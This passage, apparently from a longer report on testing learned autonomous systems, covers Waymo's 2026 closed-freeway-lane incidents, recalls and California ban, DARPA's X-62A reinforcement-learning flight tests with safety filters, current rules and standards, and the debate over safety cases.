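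The reduction varied by city (90% in San Francisco, 65% in Los Angeles) and by type of crash (96% at intersections, 48% for rear-end crashes). The record combines many versions of the software, so it can't show that the newest one is safe. The comparison with human drivers also leaves out freeways, where Waymo had its most serious regulatory trouble in 2026.

### Closed freeway lanes

In April 2026, six Waymo cars drove past ramp-closure signs into freeway construction zones in Phoenix, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had introduced measures to help the cars recognise closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction. Waymo restricted freeway driving again, recalled 3,871 vehicles, and started updating their software on 16 June. Its cars began returning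 to freeways on 25 June.

The problem came back in the autumn. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November. *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (Associated Press, 2026) describes three cars entering a construction closure on 5 November. The next day, another car tried to get past highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic.

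On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard". According to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, the department did this by changing Waymo's permit. The change in effect reduced the cars' operating domain. Waymo then paused freeway rides in all its other markets.

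On 19 November Waymo filed two more recalls, which Rivers says appear to cover its entire fleet of 4,488 vehicles. One concerned closed freeway lanes. The other came after a collision at an intersection, where a Waymo car was following an officer's directions when something briefly obstructed the officer. Waymo had finished updating the software for the intersection problem by 6 November but was still working on the freeway problem, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026).

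Waymo reported no collisions or injuries in the closed-lane incidents, so they would not have worsened its crash record. But a car that drives through a work zone when no worker is in its path could kill someone the next time. Favarò and colleagues therefore argue that a company needs to judge individual events as well as average rates.

### What could testing have caught?

Tests before release could probably have found the school-bus fault. The requirement is clear, and the oracle only has to check for one simple forbidden state, in which the car drives on while the bus's stop arm is out. The test would have to continue after the car had stopped, because the fault appeared only when the car started to move again. The recall report doesn't explain why Waymo's tests missed it.

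Construction zones are also foreseeable, but the range of possible tests is larger. According to the June recall report, the cars failed to recognise a zone or gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards. A test with only cones might miss the priority problem. Combining 40 layouts of cones with 50 other hazards would take 2,000 tests, which is practical in a simulator. The recognition problem is harder to test, because a simulator that supplies the cones' positions to the car would not show that its cameras had missed them.

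Testers also have to count how often the cars met the situation being tested. Ten million freeway miles without an incident would show little about closures if the cars met only a few. By the rule of three, showing with 95% confidence that a car enters fewer than 1% of closures takes about 300 closures without an entry. Many cars passing the same closure aren't independent trials, because they run similar software and a layout that confuses one will probably confuse the next.

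The autumn incidents suggest that tests of the June update did not cover enough different closures, though the incidents may have had a different cause. To check this repair with a different search, as with the walker, testers would need to use new closure layouts as well as those from April and May.

The obstructed officer would have been the hardest case to anticipate, because a search could vary how long the car loses sight of an officer only if someone had thought to include that variable. For situations like this, a small first release with close monitoring may be more useful than adding more simulated tests.

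### A fighter jet flown by learned agents

The X-62A VISTA is a modified F-16 fighter that the US Air Force uses to test automated flight. DARPA, the US defence research agency, used it to test RL-trained agents that had already spent a long period in simulators.

DARPA began with the AlphaDogfight Trials, a simulated contest in close-range air combat meant to make later flights less risky. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (2021) describes an entrant that switched between several policies, each trained for a different part of a fight. The eight finalists practised against DARPA's agents, one another's agents and human fighter pilots.

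*A survey of air combat behavior modeling using machine learning* (2024) reports that developers later loaded an agent onto the X-62A and flew the aircraft against simulated adversaries. Because the adversaries were simulated, the agent could make a mistake in the fight without hitting anyone. DARPA's programme manager, Ryan Hefron, said in 2023 that these flights had no major problems but some results differed from the simulations. In 2024 DARPA announced that agents had since flown against a crewed F-16. Safety pilots aboard the X-62A could take over, but DARPA said they never had to during the dogfights.

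The safeguards did not depend on the agent acting correctly. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis* (2022), a hazard analysis for a related flight test of a neural network controller, required the team to plan every scenario and try it in simulation before flying it. The plan also left enough space between the two aircraft for a safety pilot to recover, and excluded hostile opponents.

Engineers also developed a filter that, like a shield, changes unsafe commands. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) tested one with an RL controller in a simulation of the X-62A built from flight data. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) reports that a filter of this general kind passed all 14 test points in real flights in September 2024, including some in which the pilot deliberately pushed against the safety limits. A human was flying, so the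 result is evidence about the filter, not about a learned agent. Even if the 14 tests had been random samples of ordinary use, they could rule out only failure rates above about 19%.

*Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025), by an Air Force test pilot, argues that testing on the X-62A is too slow and expensive for the agents that the Air Force wants for more than 1,000 uncrewed aircraft. The X-62A tests also leave out real-world sensors and uncooperative adversaries. The flights are evidence that these agents can fly under supervision in planned scenarios, but they are much weaker evidence for sending an aircraft into combat without a pilot.

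### Rules and standards in late 2026

Most current rules require a developer to produce evidence and justify its own safety threshold, without setting a maximum failure rate for everyone. Four of the main ones are:

| Rule or standard | What it asks for | Status |
|---|---|---|
| UL 4600, a US standard for autonomous products | A safety case, independent assessment, and checks on its assumptions after release | Voluntary since its publication in 2020 |
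| UN regulation on automated driving systems | A safety management system, a safety case, track and road tests, and reporting after release | A UN working party approved a draft in January 2026 for a final vote in June, a timetable that allowed it to take effect in January 2027 at the earliest |
| European Union Aviation Safety Agency guidance on machine learning | Evidence about the training data, the learning process and the finished model, which must not keep learning in service | Guidance issued in 2024, which left RL for later. The agency proposed more detailed specifications in November 2025 |
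| EU AI Act, rules for high-risk systems | Tests before release, using measures and probability thresholds that the developer sets beforehand | The 2024 Act set dates of August 2026 for listed uses and August 2027 for products. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delays, to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest |

The AI Act's testing duties don't apply directly to cars and aircraft, which have their own EU safety laws. As passed in 2024, the Act covers some industrial machinery. The warehouse robot could count as high-risk if its learned software performs a safety function and the law requires an outside body to assess the machine.

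In the United States, federal regulators mostly act after release, through investigations and recalls. California also requires permits, and state rules in 2026 added stricter safety-readiness criteria for them. The rules also let local emergency officials declare temporary zones that driverless cars must leave, Sierra Daily News reports. Such a zone changes the operating domain within minutes, so a developer has to test whether its cars can receive the order and obey it.

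### Do safety cases discipline judgement or rationalise it?

Critics argue that a safety case can become a search for reasons to approve a decision managers have already made. Their best-known example is the Nimrod, a British military aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing 14 people. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the aircraft's safety case had missed serious dangers. The people who prepared it had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for decades. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argued in 2011 that asking engineers to show that a system is safe encourages them to notice evidence in its favour. She wanted them to look for ways it could be unsafe.

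Defenders of safety cases reply that engineers make these judgements anyway, and that writing down the argument lets someone else find the mistake. A reviewer who saw only the warehouse robot's two test results might approve it, while one who saw the multiplication could ask about the shared scanner. Haddon-Cave himself recommended keeping safety cases but making them shorter and clearer. Some newer methods require authors to list every reason they can think of to doubt a claim and answer each one. Neither side has much controlled evidence about whether safety cases reduce accidents.

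The disagreement is largely about whether a safety case can lead a company to stop. Waymo's history partly supports each side. Favarò and colleagues say single events have blocked releases and restricted cars already in service, and Waymo's safety committee restricted freeway driving in both April and May 2026. But in the autumn, after a recall for a similar problem, Waymo recorded 11 closed-lane incidents in less than six weeks, and it paused freeway rides nationwide only after California had acted. If Waymo had published its stopping rule beforehand, outsiders could check whether the company had followed it.
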